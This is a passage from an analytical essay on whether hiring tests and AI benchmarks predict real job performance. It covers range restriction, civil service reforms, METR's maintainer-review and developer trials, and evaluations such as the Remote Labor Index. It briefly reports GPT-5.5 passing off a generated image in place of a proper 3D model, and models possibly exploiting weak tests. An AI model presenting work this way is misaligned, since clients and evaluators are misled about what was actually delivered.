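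Sackett and colleagues consider a ratio of that size implausible for concurrent studies, because the employees in them were hired by some other route before they took the test. Hiring on another measure narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the measure correlates with the test. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on an old test that correlates 0.50 with the new one. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation on the new test falls by only about 11 per cent. With a correlation of 0.70, it falls by about 23 per cent. Sackett and colleagues found that different types of selection measure rarely correlate above 0.50. When there is no sound estimate of the ratio, they recommend leaving the result uncorrected and telling the client that it is probably a little low.

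Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied by identifying conditions under which range restriction also matters in concurrent studies. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that researchers should not assume the ratio of employees' to applicants' standard deviations is 1 just because it is unknown. They also object to applying one rule to all predictors. The ratio is about 0.70 for cognitive tests but about 0.90 for personality measures, so leaving out the correction underestimates the validity of cognitive tests more. When applicants' scores are missing, they suggest using the standard deviation from national norms, reduced by about 10 per cent because applicants for a particular job vary slightly less than the workforce does.

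The critics also doubt that predictive studies have more range restriction than concurrent ones. Cucina and Hayes cite a large review of clerical jobs in which the average observed correlation was 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent studies. If restriction were much heavier in the predictive studies, their correlations should have been lower. This is a good point against Sackett and colleagues, but it isn't decisive, because applicants may try harder than employees and so give more accurate scores.

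Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for ability even without a test, since they look at education and prefer people who reason well in interviews. Kulikowski adds that people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. The first argument seems right and implies some range restriction almost everywhere. The second is weaker, because sorting before people apply makes the applicants more alike too, and the correction should cover only the difference between applicants and employees. Cucina and Hayes, who otherwise take Kulikowski's side, doubt that much of this sorting occurred. Only 4 per cent of the Labor Department studies involved jobs that required a degree, and people judge their own ability poorly.

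Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. However, most of the original studies do not report how the employees were hired. The researchers accept that the critics' examples would produce strong restriction but think such cases are too uncommon to make up most of the evidence.

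Both sides therefore agree on the formulas and disagree about facts that the original researchers mostly did not record. Some correction for cognitive tests is probably right. A ratio of 1.25, halfway between no restriction and Hunter's figure, would raise 0.31 to about 0.38. That would put cognitive tests roughly level with life-history questionnaires, though a fair comparison would also have to reconsider the other predictors. Several of the critics have published a further defence, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

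A single average may be the wrong thing to argue over, because validity varies with the complexity of the job. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and their estimates ranged from 0.23 for unskilled jobs to 0.58 for professional and managerial ones. Kulikowski objects that the newer estimate mixes all of these. Cucina and Hayes add that work has become more complex since the 1970s, so the validity of cognitive tests should have risen. Sackett and colleagues suggest it might have fallen, partly because fewer people work in manufacturing and more work in teams. Supervisors therefore now rate cooperation as well as output, and cognitive tests predict cooperation less well.

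### Samples and signs

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished two ways of predicting performance. A tester can look for a *sign*, a trait that ought to lead to good work, or take a *sample* of the work. PACE's verbal puzzles tested for signs, in this case judgment and reasoning. The standard claim that PACE's researchers gave claims examiners was a sample, but they used it as a criterion, not to choose staff.

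Samples do better in the revised ranking, where the top four predictors all use material from the particular job or from the candidate's past behaviour. Sackett and colleagues later raised their estimate for assessment centres, where candidates spend a day or so on simulated management tasks, from 0.29 to 0.33, which made the top five predictors all job-specific.

A likely reason is that a sample leaves the tester less to guess. Deciding a pension claim takes reading, knowledge of the rules, patience with a long file and the sense to notice a missing page, and a sample claim tests these together in roughly the proportions the job requires. A tester who relies on signs has to identify these abilities, measure each one and weight it correctly. Structured interviews are less direct than samples, but a question about how the candidate once dealt with an angry client is still about relevant behaviour.

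A serious limitation of samples is that candidates must already know something about the work. Most of the graduates who took PACE had never decided a claim or inspected cargo. Sackett and colleagues still regard cognitive ability as the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, because it predicts how well people learn. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of about 0.50 between job knowledge tests and cognitive ability, so an employer who switches to a knowledge test is still partly selecting for ability.

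Employers normally combine several measures, and Sackett and colleagues modelled a battery of six predictors. Giving the cognitive test no weight cut the battery's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the revised ones. Cognitive tests also show the largest average gap between Black and white candidates of any predictor they reviewed. If the revised figures are right, employers can often drop the test and exclude fewer Black candidates with little loss in performance. This evidence would have been useful to the lawyers who attacked PACE for ignoring alternatives, but it came four decades later.

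### What a coefficient means for hiring

Most employers have no feeling for a validity coefficient of 0.30. One way to translate it is to split both the test scores and later performance at the median. If the test were worthless, 50 per cent of the high scorers would perform above the median. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For r = 0.30 this comes to about 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent of high scorers end up in the lower half, along with 60 per cent of the low scorers. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 for cognitive tests would give 67 per cent, and the recent 0.22 gives 57 per cent.

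These odds are modest for judging one person, but the gains add up over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter estimate the yearly gain per hire over random selection by multiplying the test's validity by the standard deviation of output in dollars and by the average standardised test score of those hired. They put the standard deviation of output at no less than 40 per cent of salary, or $16,000 for a $40,000 job. If an employer hires the top half of applicants, their test scores average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A validity of 0.51 is then worth about $6,500 a year for each person hired, and a validity of 0.31 about $4,000. On these assumptions, the two estimates in the dispute over cognitive tests differ by about $2,500 per employee per year, but even the lower one would justify paying for a test.

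The median split also doesn't show how much the very highest and lowest scorers differ. The National Research Council gives an invented example with a correlation of 0.40, in which 47 of the 100 lowest scorers perform unacceptably but only 2 of the 100 highest do. If the scores followed a bell curve, the numbers would be roughly 30 and 6. A test can therefore be poor at picking the best of several good candidates and still be useful for avoiding bad appointments.

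### The criterion problem

The studies so far have mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a better measure, or criterion, the criterion problem. The National Research Council describes two ways a criterion can fail. It is *deficient* if it leaves out an important part of the job. For example, a count of claims decided doesn't show whether the decisions were right. It is *contaminated* if it includes something that isn't part of the job, as when supervisors give higher ratings to people of their own race.

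Neither fault shows up as unreliability. Two supervisors with the same prejudice will agree, and correcting for unreliable ratings won't remove their shared error. Contamination does the most harm when the same irrelevant factor also affects the test. For example, a written test may correlate with a written measure of job knowledge partly because some people are good at written tests.

In the 1980s, the US armed forces ran an unusually large study of how well their entrance tests predicted job performance. They had traditionally checked the tests against training grades, which came largely from written tests. For the new study, the Job Performance Measurement Project, service members carried out tasks from their own jobs, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer marked each step. The services then compared the results with scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which recruits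 take before enlisting.

The correlation was positive in all 23 jobs, ranging from 0.10 to 0.49. The median was 0.26, or 0.38 after correction for range restriction. In a few jobs the correction raised the correlation much more. For Air Force specialists who maintain precision measuring equipment, it rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Under the simple formula above, an increase that large would require applicants' scores to be about three times as spread out as those of people in the job. The National Research Council sensibly asks researchers to publish both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

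Among 7,093 service members, those with the highest entrance scores did slightly better on job performance tests in their first year than those with the lowest scores did after more than three years. The services tested different people at each stage, so differences in who had left could explain part of this result.

The project also compared the criteria with one another. In nine Army jobs, performance on hands-on tasks correlated 0.35 to 0.57 with written tests of job knowledge, but only 0.18 to 0.28 with performance ratings. The ratings could still be useful, because raters may see effort and discipline, which a short practical test mostly misses. When the Army's researchers measured effort and discipline separately, questionnaires on temperament and interests improved on the ability tests' predictions and were sometimes the best predictors. The questionnaires added little to predictions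 of technical skill, so an employer who validates a test only against technical tasks will tend to discard the measures that best predict conduct.

An aptitude test's measured validity also depends on how the hands-on score weights each task. Among Marine riflemen, a general aptitude score correlated 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. Experts chose the weights, and if they had given more weight to weapons, the aptitude test would have looked less valid.

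The choice of criterion matters just as much for civilian officials. Cucina and Hayes report pooled results for reasoning tests in public-sector hiring. These are their figures for tests written to a formal logical scheme:

| Criterion | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliability and range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Simulated work | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Performance in training | 0.46 | 0.60 |

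The corrected figures for ratings and simulated work differ by more than the 1998 and 2022 estimates for cognitive tests do. Cucina and Hayes take this as evidence that ratings understate how well the tests work. They may be partly right, but their simulations were also simplified tests, and people who are good at one test are often good at another. An employer who wants to know how staff perform day to day therefore can't simply replace ratings with a simulation.

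These results make more plausible an explanation from the PACE validation studies that had looked like a convenient excuse. Customs inspectors' scores did not match their supervisors' judgments, and the researchers blamed the supervisors' limited view of the work. The military and public-sector figures show the same general pattern, and Cucina and Hayes cite later research in which a test's apparent validity depended on how much of the work supervisors could observe.

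In the military data, entrance tests correlated more strongly with written job knowledge than with hands-on performance in all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs that had both measures. PACE's correlation with a written knowledge test therefore probably overstates how well it predicted job performance, and its correlation with the work sample is more persuasive. The PACE studies also tested only people already in the job, so they could not show how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

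### Brazilian judges

Records of actual output avoid some of these problems. Brazil chooses its state judges by competitive exam, often with more than 100 candidates for each post. *Selecting Top Bureaucrats* (Dahis, Schiavon and Scot, 2025) compared judges' exam results with the number of cases they decided.

Judges in Brazil move often, so the researchers could compare the same court under different judges, and the same judge in different courts, to estimate how much of the output was due to the judge. A simple count of cases would have been misleading, because a judge in a small-claims court decides far more cases than one in a criminal court. The data covered more than 10,000 judges between 2009 and 2015, and differences between judges accounted for at least 23 per cent of the variation in cases decided.

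The researchers then matched 2,881 judges to their exam rankings. In the working paper, Dahis, Schiavon and Scot (2021) report that judges from the top fifth of their exam cohort decided about 21 per cent more cases than those from the bottom fifth. The result looks much smaller as a coefficient, because a judge whose grade was one standard deviation higher performed only 0.07 standard deviations better.

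Range restriction certainly affects this result, because the exam itself decided who became a judge. If the exam took the top 1% of candidates from a bell curve, the formula would raise the correlation from 0.07 to about 0.22. This assumes the relationship among the judges also holds for the thousands of candidates who never became judges. Nobody can check that assumption, so 0.22 is only a rough indication of how well the exam might predict performance across all applicants.

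The examination includes multiple-choice questions, essays, an oral, and written decisions in an invented civil case and an invented criminal case. The researchers had separate marks for 619 judges, and only the mark for the civil decision predicted output on its own. That mark counts for just 15 per cent of the final grade. The result fits the case for testing samples of the work rather than signs of ability, since writing decisions is a large part of a judge's job. With so few judges, though, chance may explain why the civil exercise predicted output and the very similar criminal one did not.

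The criterion is still incomplete, because a judge can clear a backlog by deciding cases badly. The researchers partly addressed this by counting hearings. Judges who decided more cases also held more hearings, so they apparently weren't saving time by skipping them. Measuring how often higher courts overturned each judge's decisions would be a better check, but Brazil had no systematic records of reversals for the period.

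## Do AI benchmark scores predict accepted work?

The study of Brazilian judges matched the exam results of 2,881 people to their output. A company choosing an AI agent may have only a dozen serious candidates and no record of their past work. It can still ask whether higher scores go with better work, but the statistics work differently for models.

### Few candidates, many copies

In a validity coefficient for models, each model counts as one case, however many tasks it does. With 23 models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.76. Even that interval is too narrow, because developers build models in families that share training data and methods, and models from one family may well fail at the same things. If the 23 models came from six families and each family counted as one case, the interval would run from about -0.52 to 0.93.

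Range restriction can also work in reverse. Researchers often include small or outdated models that no employer would consider, which widens the spread of scores and raises the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 across all the models in a study, but the scores on a buyer's shortlist have only a third of the spread. Under the range restriction formula, with U set to one third, the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.57.

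A modest coefficient is also less useful to a company that buys one model than to an employer who hires many people. An employer who hires 1,000 clerks from the top half of the scores on a test with a validity of 0.30 can expect about 600 of them to perform above the median. A company that picks one high-scoring model and runs 1,000 copies gets either 1,000 above-median workers or 1,000 below-median ones. If the model misreads a pension rule, it can also make the same error in every office on the same day, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's files.

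However, the company can test the same model that will do the work, on as many tasks as it can mark. It should look at which tasks the model fails, as well as how many. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If an agent always struggles with scanned documents, for example, the company can give those to a person.

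A coefficient also shows only whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a benchmark and clients accept 20, 25 and 30 per cent of their work, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet each score is at least 40 points above the matching acceptance rate. This mattered less in the civil service, where somebody had to fill the post and the examiners mainly needed to know who was best. A company can leave the work with its present staff, so it also needs to know how well the best model would do it.

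### Models that have seen the questions

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A model may therefore reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and it resembles a leaked examination paper. If all the models benefit equally, their scores are too high but their ranking stays the same. But newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old test, so contamination can also exaggerate progress.

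SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, is especially exposed to contamination because its 500 real problems come from 12 open-source software projects that had published their own solutions. OpenAI stopped relying on it after finding contamination and faulty design, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

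OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, says that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

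Some faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions that lack details the instructions never mention, while others raise scores by accepting incomplete solutions. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with a pass rate of 80 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have exploited weak tests, guessed the missing requirements or remembered them, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

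### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the most direct comparison so far between a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and professional judgment. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written and said whether they would accept each one.

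The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI. To see how consistent the reviews were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark's automatic test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

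Some adjustment is clearly fair, since human work would not have scored 100 either, but 47 changes are a small sample to base it on. The human acceptance rate has a confidence interval of about 55 to 81 per cent, so the adjusted 50 in the example could be anywhere from 42 to 62. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. When METR used a looser standard, counting any change that the maintainers considered at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

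METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. This seems safe, because maintainers looked at 31 of those changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where valid work had failed the tests.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem at all. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code was markedly lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code, a difference the automatic tests could not detect.

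METR also reported the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they take people.

| Model | Time horizon by automatic tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
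| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' judgments. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, but with only five models it is very uncertain. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length.

The study has other limits, most of which METR acknowledges. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The maintainers worked on old versions of the projects without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR also told them to ignore missing tests,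 which made the AI's changes easier to accept. The newest model in the study came out in the autumn of 2025, and current models are much stronger.

The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level, and it shrank to 4 points a year when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time.

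Contamination probably explains little of the gap. A model that had memorized the original solution would have passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers. By the same reasoning, a company with private code could find less of a model's work acceptable than the open-source maintainers did.

### Whole projects

The human-written solutions in METR's sample were small, changing about 17 lines of code on average. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. One project is to redesign an engagement ring and deliver a 3D model with realistic images. Another is to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

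Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* draws on 240 projects, selected from 550 that the designers collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the brief, the files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The designers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train on them. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

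Scale reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but agreement that high would be likely even by chance, because the best agent at launch had an automation rate of only 2.5 per cent. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. The agreement rate will be more informative now that agents succeed more often.

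Newer models succeed much more often. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

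Some of the rise comes from changes to the agents' set-up and budget. At launch each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. A score therefore depends on the set-up and budget as well as the model, and a company that runs the same model without the second agent would probably get worse results.

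The RLI is a demanding work sample, but it is still a test, because the evaluators only imagine a client and no client has paid for the agents' work. It also excludes projects that require communicating with the client, which is a large part of many freelancers' jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and similar benchmarks to come with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole profession.

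Burnham's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since run a test closer to an employer's own trial. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. It marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 per cent of the marking points.

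A later round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard. Work can evidently satisfy most of a marking scheme and still not be good enough to use. The eleven tasks came from one small organisation, so they are weak evidence about jobs elsewhere, but any company could run a similar trial on its own work.

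### Correlations with later results

None of these studies is a full validation study, and no published study appears to have correlated models' benchmark scores with a record of real work. At least two papers from 2026 calculate similar correlations, but both use another test as the criterion instead of real work.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models from six families four well-known tests of common sense. They checked whether the scores predicted performance on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so the researchers controlled for size, family and scores on unrelated tests. They also fitted their predictions to five families and tested them on the sixth, to avoid mistaking similarities within a family for validity.

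The common-sense scores clearly improved the predictions for two tasks, one about false beliefs and one about whether events in a story are physically possible. For most of the others, the gains were smaller or depended on how the researchers measured performance, and the predictions for sarcasm remained poor. The researchers also tried versions of the four tests with questions removed or reworded to fix known flaws. These versions mostly ranked the models in the same order and predicted the other tasks no better. Fixing a benchmark's flaws therefore does not necessarily make it a better predictor, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

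The second paper, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), proposes ranking AI agents by how well their results hold up on new tasks. It draws on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers published scores on one set of tasks and later tested some of the agents on a hidden set. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and -0.13 for carrying out the work, across 13 teams.

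The second figure is surprising, but it is weak evidence because its confidence interval runs from -0.64 to 0.45. If the organisers mostly retested the stronger teams, range restriction would also have lowered both correlations. The planning result is firmer. The public ranking predicted the hidden one fairly well, but scores fell by an average of 11.3 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores do not predict what an operator would see in use, but their data cannot establish this because nobody in the competition was operating equipment.

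*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. It does not calculate a correlation. These cases can show that such failures happen, but not how often, because people may be more likely to write up disappointing deployments.

### Can benchmarks at least rank the models?

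Defenders of benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that buyers mostly want to know which model is better. METR itself says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. The Center for AI Safety has some of the best evidence for this view. It built an AI judge to replace the RLI's human evaluators and adjusted the judge until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as people did. The judge then ranked the models almost as people had (a correlation of 0.90), but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3 per cent.

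One of those projects shows how the judge could make a mistake. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic images of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the substitution, and AI judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it asked three AI models how long an engineer would have needed to write each of several thousand code changes at OpenAI. The models' estimates had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Agreement on which changes would take longer is therefore not enough to establish how long they would take.

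Benchmark rankings are most reliable when the models are far apart. A buyer comparing this year's best model with one from two years ago can trust almost any reasonable benchmark to show which is better. Rankings are less reliable for a shortlist of models that are close together. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 per cent, Opus 5.5 at 73.5 and Fable 5.1 at 68.6 on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, law and consulting. Each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the order could easily be wrong.

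How models rank can also depend on the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one with the lower software score. GPT-5's poor showing with METR's maintainers suggests that even a software benchmark can mislead if it ignores something the employer cares about.

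Even a correct ranking may give little idea of how much better the top model is. By November, Fable 5.2 scored about 174 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Fable 5.2 also ranked first on the RLI, but nobody could have predicted from that five-point gap that it would acceptably complete twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra. A model's score on one test also doesn't show what it will score on another. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 per cent on APEX-Agents and about 21 per cent on the RLI, and a company with different work could see a figure outside that range.

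The reply therefore holds for drawing up a shortlist, but not for deciding whether to deploy. Suppose a coding agent passes 60 per cent of a benchmark's tests, so a company plans for its engineers to send back 400 of every 1,000 changes. If the engineers accept only half as many as the benchmark implies, they will send back 700. The agent may still be the best one available, but checking its work could cost more than the agent saves.

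## Does better testing improve the organisation? Evidence from reforms and field trials

A benchmark score leaves out the effort of checking an agent's work, and studies that validate tests on people similarly leave out the effect on the whole organisation. Brazilian judges with better exam results decided more cases, but that does not show that Brazil's courts work better because they choose judges by exam. To find that out, researchers have to compare organisations that changed how they hire with similar ones that did not.

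### Customs districts and post offices

The Pendleton Act of 1883 makes such a comparison possible because at first it covered only large offices. Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue at the time. The Act required the eleven customs districts with at least 50 employees to start examining applicants. The exams were fairly practical. For example, would-be clerks were tested on bookkeeping.

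The researchers used difference-in-differences, which meant comparing the change in these 11 districts after 1883 with the change in smaller ones. If costs fell by 5 per cent in the small districts and by 15 per cent in the large ones, they would attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the reform. This assumes that finances in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform, as they had before 1883.

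The exams changed who got the jobs. In their working paper, Moreira and Pérez (2021) report that new staff in posts that required an exam were 9 percentage points more likely to have come from a profession such as law or accountancy. Before the exams, fewer than one in ten had. Staff also stayed longer, but the districts did not collect significantly more revenue for each dollar they spent.

This was partly because the Act exempted posts paying less than $900 a year, so managers who wanted to keep handing out patronage jobs created more low-paid ones. The share of staff in exempt posts rose by 18 percentage points, from less than 15 per cent. In Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts that required an exam fell from 21 to three within a few years. Congress set the customs budget and didn't cut it, so districts could use the money they no longer spent on better-paid patronage jobs to create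 more low-paid ones.

The collectors who ran the districts also remained political appointees. To test whether the individual collector mattered, the researchers looked at 33 collectors who died in office, since a death is unlikely to be a response to bad results. District spending varied more than usual around those deaths, and there was weaker evidence that revenue did too. This suggests that individual collectors mattered, but not that examining them would have produced better ones.

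The finding of "no significant improvement" is also weaker than it sounds. The study had only 11 reformed districts, so it can rule out a saving of more than 17 per cent or a rise in revenue of more than 21 per cent, but nothing smaller. That refutes the Civil Service Commission's 1897 claim that the reform had cut the cost of collection by about a quarter, but it doesn't show that the exams were useless.

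A rough calculation shows why. About 22,000 people took the customs exams in the first ten years, and 2,800 got jobs. Suppose the exams had a validity of 0.30 and the districts always appointed the top scorers, whose marks would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If one standard deviation of performance is worth 40 per cent of salary, as Schmidt and Hunter assumed, the average hire would be worth about 20 per cent of salary more than a random applicant. By 1893 nearly 60 per cent of the staff had entered by exam, so the total gain would be about 12 per cent of payroll, which the study would probably have missed.

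The post office offers a larger sample. The Act covered 23 big-city post offices in 1883, and a presidential order added 556 more in 1893. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2024) compared cities that came under the rules with cities not yet covered. Their main measure was the number of items each office sent to the wrong place. Railway mail clerks, who worked for a different branch, recorded these errors, so a post office could not understate its own.

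| | Customs districts | Post offices |
|---|---|---|
| Places that had to hire by exam | 11 | Nearly 600 |
| Exempt posts | Those under $900 a year, the collector and some senior aides | No clerks or carriers |
| Background of new staff | More from professions, fewer unskilled | Little measurable change |
| Fall in turnover | 27% | 25–28% |
| Performance | No significant change in revenue per dollar spent | 15–20% fewer delivery errors, 10–12% lower cost per item |

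The cost figure comes only from the first wave of cities, but errors fell by similar amounts in both waves. Because the waves were ten years apart, some other event in 1883 or 1893 is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

The two studies contradict each other less than the table suggests. In their working paper, Aneja and Xu (2023) point out that their estimate lies within the customs study's margins of error, so an equally large improvement in the customs districts could have gone undetected. Customs revenue also depends on how much merchants import, whereas a misdirected letter is nearly always a clerk's mistake. Still, the exemptions probably made a difference, because postmasters had no low-paid clerks' posts to fill with party supporters.

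### Was it the exam?

Xu told the American Economic Association in 2024 that lower turnover seemed to be the main cause of the post office's improvement. Most of the evidence is against better recruits being the cause. Five years after the reform, patronage appointees still made up half the staff of an average reformed office, and they too had become less likely to leave. Errors fell most in election years, when the winning party had previously replaced many of the clerks.

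It remains unclear whether the exams helped reduce errors. Aneja and Xu could compare recruits only on crude measures such as age, literacy and birthplace, so they would have missed any difference in how well recruits sorted mail. The fall in errors also grew over several years before levelling off, which could reflect clerks gaining experience, a growing share of clerks who had passed an exam, or both.

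Aneja and Xu treat the law as protecting staff from arbitrary dismissal, while Moreira and Pérez stress that managers could still dismiss people almost at will. Turnover could have fallen even without that protection, because a manager who can't give a job to a friend has less reason to dismiss the person in it.

### Developers who felt faster

A company introducing AI can run a cleaner comparison than Congress did, because it can choose at random who gets to use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

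The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. They were quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlations were about 0.6), so they understood their own work well and misjudged only how AI affected their speed.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found support for five, though they call this part speculative because there were so few developers. The developers knew their projects very well, and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. The projects were also old and large, averaging over a million lines of code. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. METR's maintainers later rejected AI-written changes for some of the same shortcomings.

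That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Neither result is statistically significant. The confidence intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

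METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers would no longer work without AI. Some declined to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. As with range restriction, the data leave out the cases that would show the biggest difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

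Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and could not say how many hours the first task had taken.

### Customer service, email and sales

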